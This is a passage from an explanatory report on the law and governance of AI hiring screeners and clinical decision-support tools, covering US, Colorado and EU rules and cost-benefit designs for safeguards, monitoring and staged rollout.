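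There is less evidence on notices and appeals. The applicant who exposed the alleged age limit at iTutorGroup ran her own test, without help from any notice. Thalamus reports better accuracy after its repairs and says it has no evidence that wrong grades affected interviews. It has not published a comparison of interview rates for applicants with and without wrong grades, which would test for an effect more directly.

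An employer could run its own trial by randomly splitting the example screener's 1,800 rejected applicants into two groups of 900, then sending one group only the reasons for rejection and the other the reasons plus the data used. If recruiters then confirmed nine errors in the first group and 22 in the second, a two-proportion z-test would give z = 2.4, which is good evidence that seeing the data helps people find mistakes. The employer should also count how many corrections led to an interview, because correcting a record does little for the applicant if no decision changes.

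## What the law requires and who is liable

An employer that learns its screener rejects good applicants can fix the tool or ignore the finding. The law can require a fix, but that works only if someone checks whether employers comply and those that don't face consequences. American and European rules differ most on those two points.

### Discrimination without intent

US law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. Disparate treatment means rejecting people because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a test that rejects one group much more often than another, even unintentionally. This can be illegal unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. In age cases, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

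Most complaints about screeners rely on disparate impact, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. A low impact ratio is often the first evidence of it.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC's guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms was later deleted. Applicants can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. But without help from the federal agencies, they now have to pay for the case and find the disparity themselves, which is hard when most applicants see only their own rejection.

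### When a provider acts for the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says he was rejected 80 to 100 times by software from Workday, which supplies personnel systems to many employers. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, and the applicants in the Eightfold case later sued their software provider too. Judge Rita Lin has since made three important rulings in Mobley's case.

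| Date | What she allowed | What she dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claims that Workday discriminated, without intent, as the employers' agent | Claims that Workday was an employment agency or discriminated on purpose |
| 16 May 2025 | Notice to other applicants aged 40 or over, who may join the age claim | – |
| 22 June 2026 | Claims under California law, and a disability claim about signs of illness such as medical leave | A new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory based on how Workday hires its own staff |

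The first ruling matters most to providers because, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains, it means that a company selling AI hiring tools could be directly liable as an agent. Lin relied on an earlier court decision that an agent can be liable when an employer hands over work that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. According to her opinion, as quoted by National Law Review, Mobley alleged that Workday's software does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommends some candidates and rejects others.

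A program that removes everyone without a nursing licence only applies the employer's rule, but the example screener chooses 600 people by its own estimate of who is qualified. Under this reasoning, its provider could well count as an agent.

The 2025 ruling was preliminary. It lets other applicants join the age claim, but Workday can still argue that their situations are too different for a single case. Workday said the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that a group of that size would only reflect how many people Workday was accused of harming. A joint case is well suited to situations where thousands of employers depend on one provider, because one claim can cover a fault that affects applicants at all of them. However, pooled evidence could hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records.

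In June 2026, Lin held that Workday can be directly liable under California law for what it does on employers' behalf, even if the employers are not liable. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* adds that the law can protect applicants outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin dismissed the Asian American claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

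Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the tools assess only qualifications. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. If Workday can show that recruiters examine the applications its software ranks low, the agent theory becomes much weaker.

### New York City's published audits

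New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.5. Applicants can use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

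An audit that pools different jobs would also report a perfect 1.0 for the invented warehouse and finance jobs with opposite biases.

The larger weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and publish nothing. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched 391 employers' websites and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers had no such tool, had one that the law doesn't cover, or broke the law.

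In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations.

### Colorado's notices and human reviews

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The act covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, including a hiring decision. Under the state's new rules, a score or ranking is presumed to have materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer saw it before or while deciding.

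To overcome that presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had and whether the recruiter could disagree, according to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a newsletter for recruiters. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, similarly points out that a human review of every result does not exempt an employer from the act. The example screener would almost certainly fall under the act, because recruiters read only the applications it selects.

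The provider must tell employers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limits and how to review its results. It must also report important updates "within a reasonable time", which may be after an update has changed the results, so an employer that wants advance warning needs to secure it by contract.

The employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's part in the decision and how to request the data, correct mistakes and get a human review. By then, someone else may have the job. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision. They must look at the original evidence and can't simply default to the tool's result.

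An employer can refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains that the employer must support a refusal with specific evidence about factors such as cost, potential harm and available staff. The hypothetical employer with 90 appeals would struggle to justify refusing them, because it could handle them in about ten hours by correcting factual errors first.

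Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). If the invented employer sent none of its 1,800 rejected applicants a notice, and a court treated each missing notice as a violation, the maximum would be $36 million. The risk is far smaller in practice because, until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated. The legislature also budgeted only $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time employee.

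Applicants can't sue over a missing notice, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. The court then divides fault between the provider and the employer. If damages are $500,000 and the provider is 60% at fault, its share is $300,000. The act cancels contract terms that would shift this liability to the other party. But the provider is not liable if the employer used the tool in a way the provider never intended or advertised, so a written list of permitted uses can affect whether the provider is liable.

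The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may begin later because the AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, and xAI has 28 days from then to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The law firm notes that xAI might not file a motion.

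### California and Illinois

California regulates hiring tools through civil rights regulations and privacy rules. The civil rights regulations have applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring since October 2025. They require employers to keep related records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. The privacy rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They give people rights to notice and information, but cover only companies subject to the state's privacy law and tools that replace, or almost replace, human decisions. Having a recruiter genuinely review each case can therefore exempt a tool from California's privacy rules, but not from Colorado's act.

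Since January 2026, House Bill 3773 in Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. It also bans using postcodes as a substitute for a protected trait and requires employers to tell people when they use AI. Unlike Colorado's notice duties, the Illinois duties are part of a human rights law that lets individuals bring complaints.

### Medical software that avoids federal review

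The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
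2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes.
3. It supports a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

| Tool | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Example clinic tool, with the reasons for each alert | Probably not a device |
| The same tool, with only a red mark | Probably a device, because of the fourth criterion |
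| Software that finds signs of cancer on chest X-rays | A device, because of the first criterion |
| Symptom checker for patients | Does not meet the third criterion |

The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's position on single recommendations. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options, even when only one made sense. Covington explains that the FDA will now choose not to enforce device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The agency did not change its interpretation of the law, so a later administration could easily reverse this policy. The guidance does not explain how a company should decide that only one option is appropriate.

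The FDA took a similar approach to some software that drafts a radiologist's report, provided it works from the radiologist's findings and not from the image. It stayed strict on urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to review the reasons for the advice. A sepsis alert could fail the fourth criterion for this reason, but the guidance does not define how urgent a decision must be for the software to fail.

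Independent review matters because the law relies on the clinician to catch errors that the FDA hasn't looked for. However, the criterion concerns whether the software is intended to make that review possible, not how clinicians use it. The health workers in the Nigerian study could read the model's feedback but struggled to tell good advice from bad, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA says advice should rest on well-understood sources such as clinical guidelines, but its guidance doesn't address how a language model could meet the criteria.

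A provider can make alerts easier to review by having each one quote the guideline and the facts in the note that triggered it. The clinician can then check both, even if nobody can fully explain the model. Software that avoids device review is still subject to other laws. For example, prosecutors pursued Practice Fusion over its opioid alert under the anti-kickback law.

### Transparency and insurance denials

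Federal rules have also required makers of certified health-record software to give clinics information about the predictive tools they supply. Since January 2025, that information has included 31 items, such as how the maker trained the tool and tested it for fairness. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement. A clinic should therefore write the items it needs into its contracts, including those with companies outside the certification programme.

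Colorado's new act adds little protection for patients. It exempts most health care providers and insurers from its notice and review duties, except when they make employment decisions, and it exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. A Colorado hospital would have to explain its screener's part in rejecting a nurse, but for most uses of such tools in patient care it would only have to give patients general notice that it uses advanced technology. When a tool helps decide whether patients qualify for financial assistance, however, the hospital must describe the tool's role and the information it relied on, and tell patients how to request a correction or, where applicable, a human review.

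Some states have separate rules for insurers. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Colorado passed House Bill 26-1139, which sets requirements for AI in insurers' reviews of care, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary for the state legislature. But in the nH Predict dispute, UnitedHealth says a doctor already makes every denial, so requiring a doctor's decision would not settle whether the tool's forecast influenced it. State limits may also not apply to private Medicare plans, since federal law overrode most of the state-law claims in that case.

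### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A 2026 amendment delayed the Act's duties for these tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

| Duty | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, before use | Describe the tool's purpose, training data and limits | Manage risks, check the data, test accuracy and security, design for human oversight and document the system |
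| Provider, during use | Report important updates to employers | Monitor the tool, correct faults and report serious incidents |
| Deployer, before use | Tell applicants about the tool | Assign trained people to oversee it, and inform workers and applicants |
| Deployer, after a rejection | Explain the tool's role, correct data and offer a human review | Explain the tool's role and the main reasons on request |
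| Records | Three years | Automatic logs for at least six months |
| Maximum fine | $20,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher |

European law requires providers to look for faults before anyone complains. Providers of hiring tools normally assess their own compliance without outside review, while many medical devices need approval from an independent body. An employer can also become a provider under the AI Act if it turns a general chatbot into a screener, and it would then have a provider's duties as well as an employer's.

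Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a rejected job applicant would have to seek compensation under discrimination or privacy law.

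### What audits, reviews and lawsuits catch

Audits, reviews before sale and lawsuits find different faults.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular audit | Differences between groups in live results | Faults outside the audit, or hidden by pooled data | Auditor's fees and data collection |
| Review before sale | Dangerous faults that appear in tests | Faults that depend on local patients or later updates | Delay for good tools as well as bad ones |
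| Liability | Harm that someone can trace and prove | Harm that nobody notices | Legal costs, and useful tools withdrawn out of caution |

Delaying good tools can do a lot of harm. Suppose a regulator spends 90 days reviewing ten clinic tools. Nine would each prevent 42 treatment errors a day, like the example tool, and the tenth would add 20 a day for two years before anyone noticed. The delay allows 9 × 42 × 90 = 34,020 errors that the good tools would have prevented, while blocking the bad tool prevents 20 × 730 = 14,600. If all the errors are equally serious, the review does more harm than good. If the bad tool's errors are three times as serious, they count as 43,800 and the review is worthwhile. This supports the FDA's decision to concentrate on riskier software, as long as clinics test the rest silently on their own patients.

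Liability avoids this delay, but it depends on people discovering the harm. Suppose repairing a biased screener costs $60,000 and losing a lawsuit would cost $1 million. If the chance of losing a lawsuit is 3%, the expected cost is $30,000, and the employer saves money by leaving the fault alone. If notices and access to data raise the chance to 9%, the expected cost is $90,000, and the repair is cheaper. Even then, proof can be difficult. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) cites two recent decisions showing that an employer can win without the court deciding whether it used AI.

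The same calculation can lead an employer to abandon a useful tool. If the example employer values its 200 additional qualified applicants at $40,000 and expects legal costs of $50,000 that no repair would reduce, it will stop using the screener. Its recruiters may be just as biased, but they leave fewer records to examine.

Business groups fear this outcome in Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the presumption about scores on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of the rules' cost to businesses. This criticism is fair, because without an estimate nobody can compare the costs with the harm the rules prevent. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations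 asked for stronger rules instead.

The case for stronger rules is that individual notices can fail to reveal bias. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that, at the signing of Colorado's act, Senate President James Coleman said he had once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later when he applied as James. If software had treated the two names differently, a notice that correctly listed his data would not have exposed the bias. A matched-pair test might have, but the new act doesn't require one. The act also dropped the 2024 law's impact assessments and general duty of care, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

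Colorado could cheaply recover some of that protection by having employers calculate impact ratios for each job from their own records and report any large and statistically significant gap to the attorney general. This would give the state evidence of bias that no single applicant could collect, but the attorney general's office has the equivalent of two-fifths of an employee and would need more staff to act on it.

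## Two complete designs and how much benefit they keep

Few employers or clinics can afford every safeguard, because each takes reading time, staff hours or money that could have gone into hiring or care. A safeguard pays for itself when it costs less than the harm it prevents on average:

*C < p × h × e*

Here *C* is the safeguard's cost, *p* is the chance of the failure, *h* is the harm if the failure happens, and *e* is the share of that harm the safeguard prevents. Cost and harm must use the same unit and cover the same period.

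For the invented screener, reading 60 random rejections keeps 188 of the benefit of 200, so the sample costs 12 qualified applicants a round. Suppose a faulty update would make the screener miss another 120 qualified people in a round, and the sample would prevent half of that loss. The sample then pays if:

*p* > 12 / (120 × 0.5) = 0.20, or 20%

The assumed half is about right for a sample of this size. Such a sample normally contains about three qualified people. If the employer holds back all rejections whenever the sample contains eight or more qualified people, it will catch this fault in the same round about 45% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal rounds.

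Safeguards overlap, so a safeguard's *e* should count only the harm that the others would let through. If a nightly test already prevents half of the loss, the sample can prevent only half of the rest. The sample's *e* falls to 0.25, and *p* must exceed 40%.

The chance of failure is the hardest figure to estimate. After 20 rounds without such a fault, *p* could still be as high as 14%, but that is below the 20% needed to justify the sample by this calculation. The employer still has a reason to keep the sample, because it can show whether the screener wrongly rejects qualified people from one group more often, a harm that this calculation shouldn't be used to weigh.

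### Discrimination and death

If an illegal age limit raised the number of qualified people on the shortlist from 300 to 310, it would count as an improvement under the rule. An employer should therefore first discard any design that breaks the law, then use the rule to compare the others.

A clinic can't do the same with deaths. It can't guarantee that a medical tool will never contribute to one, and if it switched the example tool off, 42 treatment errors a day would go uncaught, some of which could also be fatal.

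British safety law handles this by giving harm more weight than cost. According to the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a precaution counts as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE has no formula for "grossly", but one of its divisions starts with a cost limit of three times the benefit for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public.

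Multiplying the right-hand side of the rule by such a factor makes safeguards easier to justify. In the calculation above, a factor of 3 would lower the required *p* from 20% to 6.7%, and a factor of 10 would lower it to 2%. These factors originated in a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station, so a clinic can use the method but has to justify its own factor.

Stating the trade-off in its original units also helps. Suppose a second clinician checks ten high-risk prescriptions a day, at five minutes each, and this prevents one death in ten years. Over that time, the checks take about 3,000 hours, enough for 12,000 visits of 15 minutes. If the clinic converted the death into "treatment errors", it would hide the choice between preventing one death and providing those visits.

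### The screener design

The pause readings in the table are assumed settings. Costs are per hiring round, and "applicants" means qualified people whose applications recruiters no longer read.

| Failure it stops | Technical | Policy | Social | Cost | Who runs it | Pause when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure: missing qualified people | Matched-pair tests; unreadable files go to recruiters | Written target before purchase | Recruiters read 60 random rejections | 14.5 applicants | Hiring manager | 8 or more of the 60 are qualified |
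| Alignment failure: rejecting more of one group | Impact ratio for each job | Separate storage for race and gender answers | Appeals, with reasons and data | 9.9 hours | Compliance officer and appeals staff | Ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is beyond ±1.96 |
| Misuse by applicants: hidden text | Scoring of a cleaned copy | Rule announced in advance | Recruiter checks every flag | 4 applicants, 1.5 hours | Recruiters | 70 or more flags appear (46 expected) |
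| Misuse by the employer: a forbidden rule | Locked settings, reruns and a protected log | Approval from outside the hiring team | Auditor compares the shortlist with the people considered | Auditor's fee | Internal audit | Any setting changes without approval |
| Automation bias | Score hidden until the recruiter has read the application | Enough reading time for each application | 12 test cases | 3 applicants | Hiring manager | Recruiters get fewer than 84 of the last 120 test cases right |
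| Single-provider dependence | Separate lottery for the last 100 places; nightly test | Fresh assessment after 60 days; notice of changes | Recruiters report faults to the provider | 2.5 applicants | Provider, with checks by the employer | 5 of 50 stored results change |

The design uses a lottery instead of a second model. With the correlation of 0.6 assumed earlier, adding a second model finds no additional qualified people if recruiters can still read only 600 applications, and it requires sending 2,400 people's data to another company. The lottery loses only 2.5 qualified applicants and needs no new provider. If recruiters had time to read 732 applications, the second model would be better.

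The design cleans flagged applications instead of rejecting them all, which spares about 24 honest applicants a round. Appeals have their own staff.

| Safeguard | Change in qualified applicants read | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random rejections | −12 | A quarter of the people they displace are qualified |
| 12 test cases | −3 | The same |
| 30 unreadable files | −2.5 | The same, and one in six of the 30 is qualified |
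| Lottery | −2.5 | 25 of 100 are qualified just above the cut-off and 20 of 100 just below |
| Cleaning | −2 | It damages one résumé in a hundred |
| Rejecting confirmed hidden text | −2 | 1% of applicants hide text |
| **Total** | **−24** | |

The benefit falls from 200 to 176, a retained benefit of 0.88. If appeals also find ten qualified people, as assumed earlier, it rises to 186, or 0.93. But the 0.93 figure includes 9.9 hours of extra work, so 0.88 is the fairer comparison. If recruiters handled the appeals during their normal reading time, the benefit would be 112 at best, or 0.56. Appeals and checks of flagged files together add 11.4 hours to the 20 that recruiters already spend reading.

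The assumption that matters most is how many of the lowest-ranked people on the shortlist are qualified, because the sample, test cases and unreadable files take the places of 102 of these people.

| Qualified share of the 102 displaced people (assumed) | Benefit | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 191 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 176 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 150 | 0.75 |

The employer can measure this share by looking at the bottom 100 of its last shortlist. It can also avoid the problem by paying for 102 extra readings, which take 3.4 hours at two minutes each. Nobody then loses a place to the sample, and the benefit is about 201. For most employers, paying for those hours would be better than buying a second model.

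### The clinic design

This table gives costs per year in treatment errors that the tool no longer averts. The pause readings are again assumed.

| Failure it stops | Technical | Policy | Social | Cost | Who runs it | Pause when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure: missed errors and false alarms | Current alert threshold; no advice on incomplete notes | Exception for dangerous errors | Clinicians review 20 unflagged visits a day | 511 errors, plus review time | Clinical lead | More than 42 of 600 unflagged visits contain errors (27 expected) |
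| Ignored good alerts and obeyed bad ones | Each alert quotes its guideline and facts | No bonuses for obeying alerts | Panel reviews 100 alerts a week; staff can stop the tool | 101 errors, plus review time | Medical director | Clinicians act on under 60% of correct alerts over four weeks |
| Misuse by outsiders: false records | Independent drug-interaction check | No advice until staff confirm outside records | Staff ask the pharmacy or patient | 148 errors | Pharmacist | Two dangerous recommendations appear in a day |
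| Misuse by insiders: sponsored advice | Locked rules and a protected log | Outside approval of sponsored content | Clinicians see who paid | Reviewer's fee | Reviewer chosen by the clinic | A drug's share rises by four standard errors |
| Single-provider dependence | Tested backup; 50 test cases a night | 120 days' notice; regular data export | Staff practise with the backup and on paper | 4 errors, plus the backup's fee | IT lead | 5 of 50 test answers change |

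The clinic keeps its current alert threshold because the lower one would avert only 28 errors a day if clinicians became tired of alerts. Showing the 100 extra alerts as yellow bells might avert three more errors a day, but it could also cause nearly as many. Ninety of the extra alerts are false. If clinicians open three in ten of the false ones, and one in ten of the opened alerts leads them to a worse treatment, the bells add 2.7 errors a day. The clinic should try the yellow bells with some of its clinicians before adding them for everyone.

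The backup easily passes the cost rule. Half a day of practice with it each year causes about four errors, while a ready backup would prevent 605 errors during an 18-day suspension. With a small fee, the backup is worth having even if such a suspension happens only once in 140 years.

Every task, including the provider's, needs a named person. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers and deployers explicitly divide monitoring duties when they agree on the purchase. Otherwise, each may assume the other is watching the false-alarm rate.

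| Item | Errors averted in a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tool without safeguards | 15,253 | 44 hours of outages, spread evenly over visits |
| No advice on incomplete notes | −511 | These notes account for 2 of 60 correct flags a day |
| No advice on unconfirmed records | −148 | 50 visits a day need an outside record, and staff confirm four in five |
| Backup | +54 | It is 80% as good and takes half an hour to start |
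| Needless stops by staff | −101 | One two-hour stop a month |
| Practice with the backup | −4 | Half a day a year |
| **Tool with safeguards** | **14,543** | Clinicians act on 70% of correct alerts |

The retained benefit is 14,543 / 15,253, or 0.95. It could be higher, because withholding advice on incomplete notes also removes 27 of the 45 daily false flags. If one in ten false flags leads to a worse treatment, the retained benefit is about 1.02, meaning the design averts slightly more errors than the unprotected tool.

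The result here depends most on the assumed share of correct alerts that clinicians act on. The table varies this share for the protected tool and keeps it at 70% for the unprotected one.

| Correct alerts acted on, with safeguards (assumed) | Errors averted in a year | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,388 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 12,465 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 14,543 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 16,621 | 1.09 |

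A fall of ten percentage points does more damage than all the other losses in the design combined, so the panel reviews alerts every week. About 76 of each week's 100 alerts will be correct, so four weeks of reviews give a margin of error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to tell 70% from 60%, which one week of reviews could not do.

Retained benefit can also be high when a tool averts few errors. In the 2026 trial in Kenya, clinicians fully followed only 20% of the red-alert advice that the panel reviewed. If clinicians at the example clinic acted on 20% of correct alerts with or without safeguards, the retained benefit would still be 0.95, but the tool would avert only about 12 errors a day. The clinic should therefore report both the retained benefit and the number of errors averted.

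### Pausing without switching everything off

With many readings, some will cross their limits by chance. If each of the screener's six readings gave a false alarm in 2% of rounds, about one round in nine would pause unnecessarily. A pause should therefore begin with a quick check. When the audit sample contains eight qualified people, recruiters can spend two hours reading another 60 rejections before the employer sends any rejection emails.

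*AEGIS* describes a similar approach for medical AI that learns from new data. The system compares each new version with a minimum standard and with a fixed earlier result. The second comparison catches a gradual decline over many updates. The system can then approve the version, approve it with conditions, refer it to clinicians or reject it. In a test on sepsis prediction, differences between sites led to a conditional approval, and a drop from the earlier result led to a clinical review.

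### Where safeguards conflict

A second provider protects against outages but gives another company access to sensitive data. If we assume each provider has a 1% chance of a data breach in a year, using two raises the clinic's risk to almost 2%. The clinic can reduce the harm by testing the backup on old notes without names and sending it live visits only during an outage. If outages total 44 hours a year and visits are spread evenly over the year, the backup receives about 1,825 visits a year instead of 365,000. The employer can likewise send applications to a backup only if its main screener is down for too long.

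Detailed reasons for a decision help honest applicants correct mistakes but also show dishonest ones what to write. The screener is therefore designed to disclose the facts and criteria behind a decision but keep test answers and the hidden-text detector's settings secret.

Some protections require applicants to reveal more about themselves. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) describes an employer whose screener may disadvantage disabled applicants. The employer sends anyone who declares a disability to manual review instead. This helps only those willing to disclose a disability, so the employer should let any applicant request manual review without giving a reason.

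Extensive records let investigators reconstruct a decision, but they also give thieves more data to steal. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's managers could see the inputs, alert colours and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, which helped them discover that clinicians were leaving good alerts unanswered. An employer with ten hiring rounds a year would have to keep records of 96,000 applications under California's four-year rule.

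Deleting old entries would break the chain of codes that reveals tampering. The system can instead store personal details separately, so that the chain contains only a code calculated from those details and a random number. When the legal period ends, the employer deletes the details and the random number. The chain stays intact, and nobody can use the code to identify the applicant.

Clinicians review alerts less carefully when there are more of them, as Penda found with AI Consult. A clinician who also has to confirm records, read reasons and review 20 old visits has less time and attention for the alert on the screen, so the clinic should schedule the reviews of old visits outside patient hours.

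### From a silent run to full use

Clinical guidance largely agrees on the order of steps for launching a tool. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* advises clinics to name an accountable clinician, measure how well they work without the tool, and set rules in advance for success, suspension and stopping. Clinics then run a silent test, followed by a limited pilot. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* adds that the silent test should count alerts, and that a clinic should suspend a tool when required data are missing or its performance leaves the agreed limits. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reports that Duke Health's oversight system has four phases, including a silent one, with checkpoints between them.

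The limits are harder to find. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that existing frameworks don't specify which warning sign should trigger a formal re-evaluation. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use. But CHAI, the coalition that developed guidance with the commission, says organisations can interpret that guidance flexibly, so two hospitals could follow it and still pause the same tool at very different readings.

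*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why a silent run needs live data. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on old images but fell to 0.50 in the silent run, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger, but adding age and the side of the body to the model barely helped. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model, which scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. They needed a second trial because they had used the first one to find the fix.

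A silent run can't reveal every problem. At Penda, AI Consult slowed down once many clinicians used it at once, which staff discovered only by watching clinicians work. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after patients had left for the pharmacy, so even a fast alert came too late.

*Responsible AI in Recruitment* recommends a similar process for hiring, but one that starts with a pilot that includes jobseekers from different backgrounds, followed by regular tests. In one of its illustrative examples, an employer asks for a bias audit every six months and after major updates, and the supplier withdraws an update when fewer women apply. REC, a trade body for British recruiters, tells employers to agree acceptable gaps between groups before they use a tool, which makes a bad result harder to excuse later.

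The table applies these stages to both examples. Its limits are assumed.

| Stage | Example screener | Example clinic tool | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Scores applications as they arrive, but nobody sees the scores | Runs with hidden alerts for five days | The screener can't read 3% of files, or the clinic tool catches under half of errors among adults or children |
| Limited use | Chooses 300 applications from a random half of the 2,400 | Shows alerts to a random half of clinicians for four weeks | The 300 include fewer than 100 qualified people, or clinicians act on under 60% of correct alerts |
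| Full use | Chooses from all applications | Shows alerts to all clinicians | Any pause reading appears and the quick check confirms it |

The screener's silent run doesn't delay hiring, because applications usually arrive for days or weeks before recruiters read them. It can reveal unreadable files and unstable scores, but it can't show whether the screener chooses good people. Limited use can test that. Recruiters read 300 applications that the screener chose from one half of the pool and 300 chosen at random from the other half. The screener's choices should include about 150 qualified people, compared with about 50 in the random group. The screener would have rejected about 225 of the random applications, so one round provides almost as much evidence about missed applicants as four normal audit samples.

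This round has a benefit of 100 instead of 200. If nine full rounds follow at 176 each, the screener's first-year total is 1,684 out of a possible 2,000, a retained benefit of 0.84. For the clinic, five silent days and four weeks of limited use reduce the first-year total to about 13,790 errors averted, a retained benefit of 0.90. In later years, the retained benefit returns to 0.88 for the screener and 0.95 for the clinic.

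Four weeks is too short to tell whether patients recover better. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* includes a randomised trial as one of six stages for AI that helps choose heart drugs. The example clinic would need at least 139 days to enrol the 139,000 people that one of the Kenyan researchers thought necessary. Half of the patients would go without the tool during the trial, so about 2,800 more errors would get through. These are serious drawbacks for a single clinic, but clinics that share a tool could run the trial together and finish much sooner.

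A new version of the model should go back to an earlier stage. *From model failure to system harm* recommends matching the amount of retesting to the size of the change. Adding a sentence to an alert might require rerunning only the stored test cases, while a new underlying model needs another silent run. *DEPLOYR* describes Stanford's silent tests of 12 models that predict laboratory results and reports that performance on live patients varied, so a good result for one model doesn't justify skipping the test for the next.

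The employer and clinic should also decide in advance when to retire the tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations do this. A reasonable rule is to retire a tool that fails the same reading twice after a repair, or that no longer does better than the staff would without it. For the screener, the baseline is the number of qualified people recruiters could find by skimming. If that number is 150, the protected screener still adds 126, but only while its shortlists stay this good.
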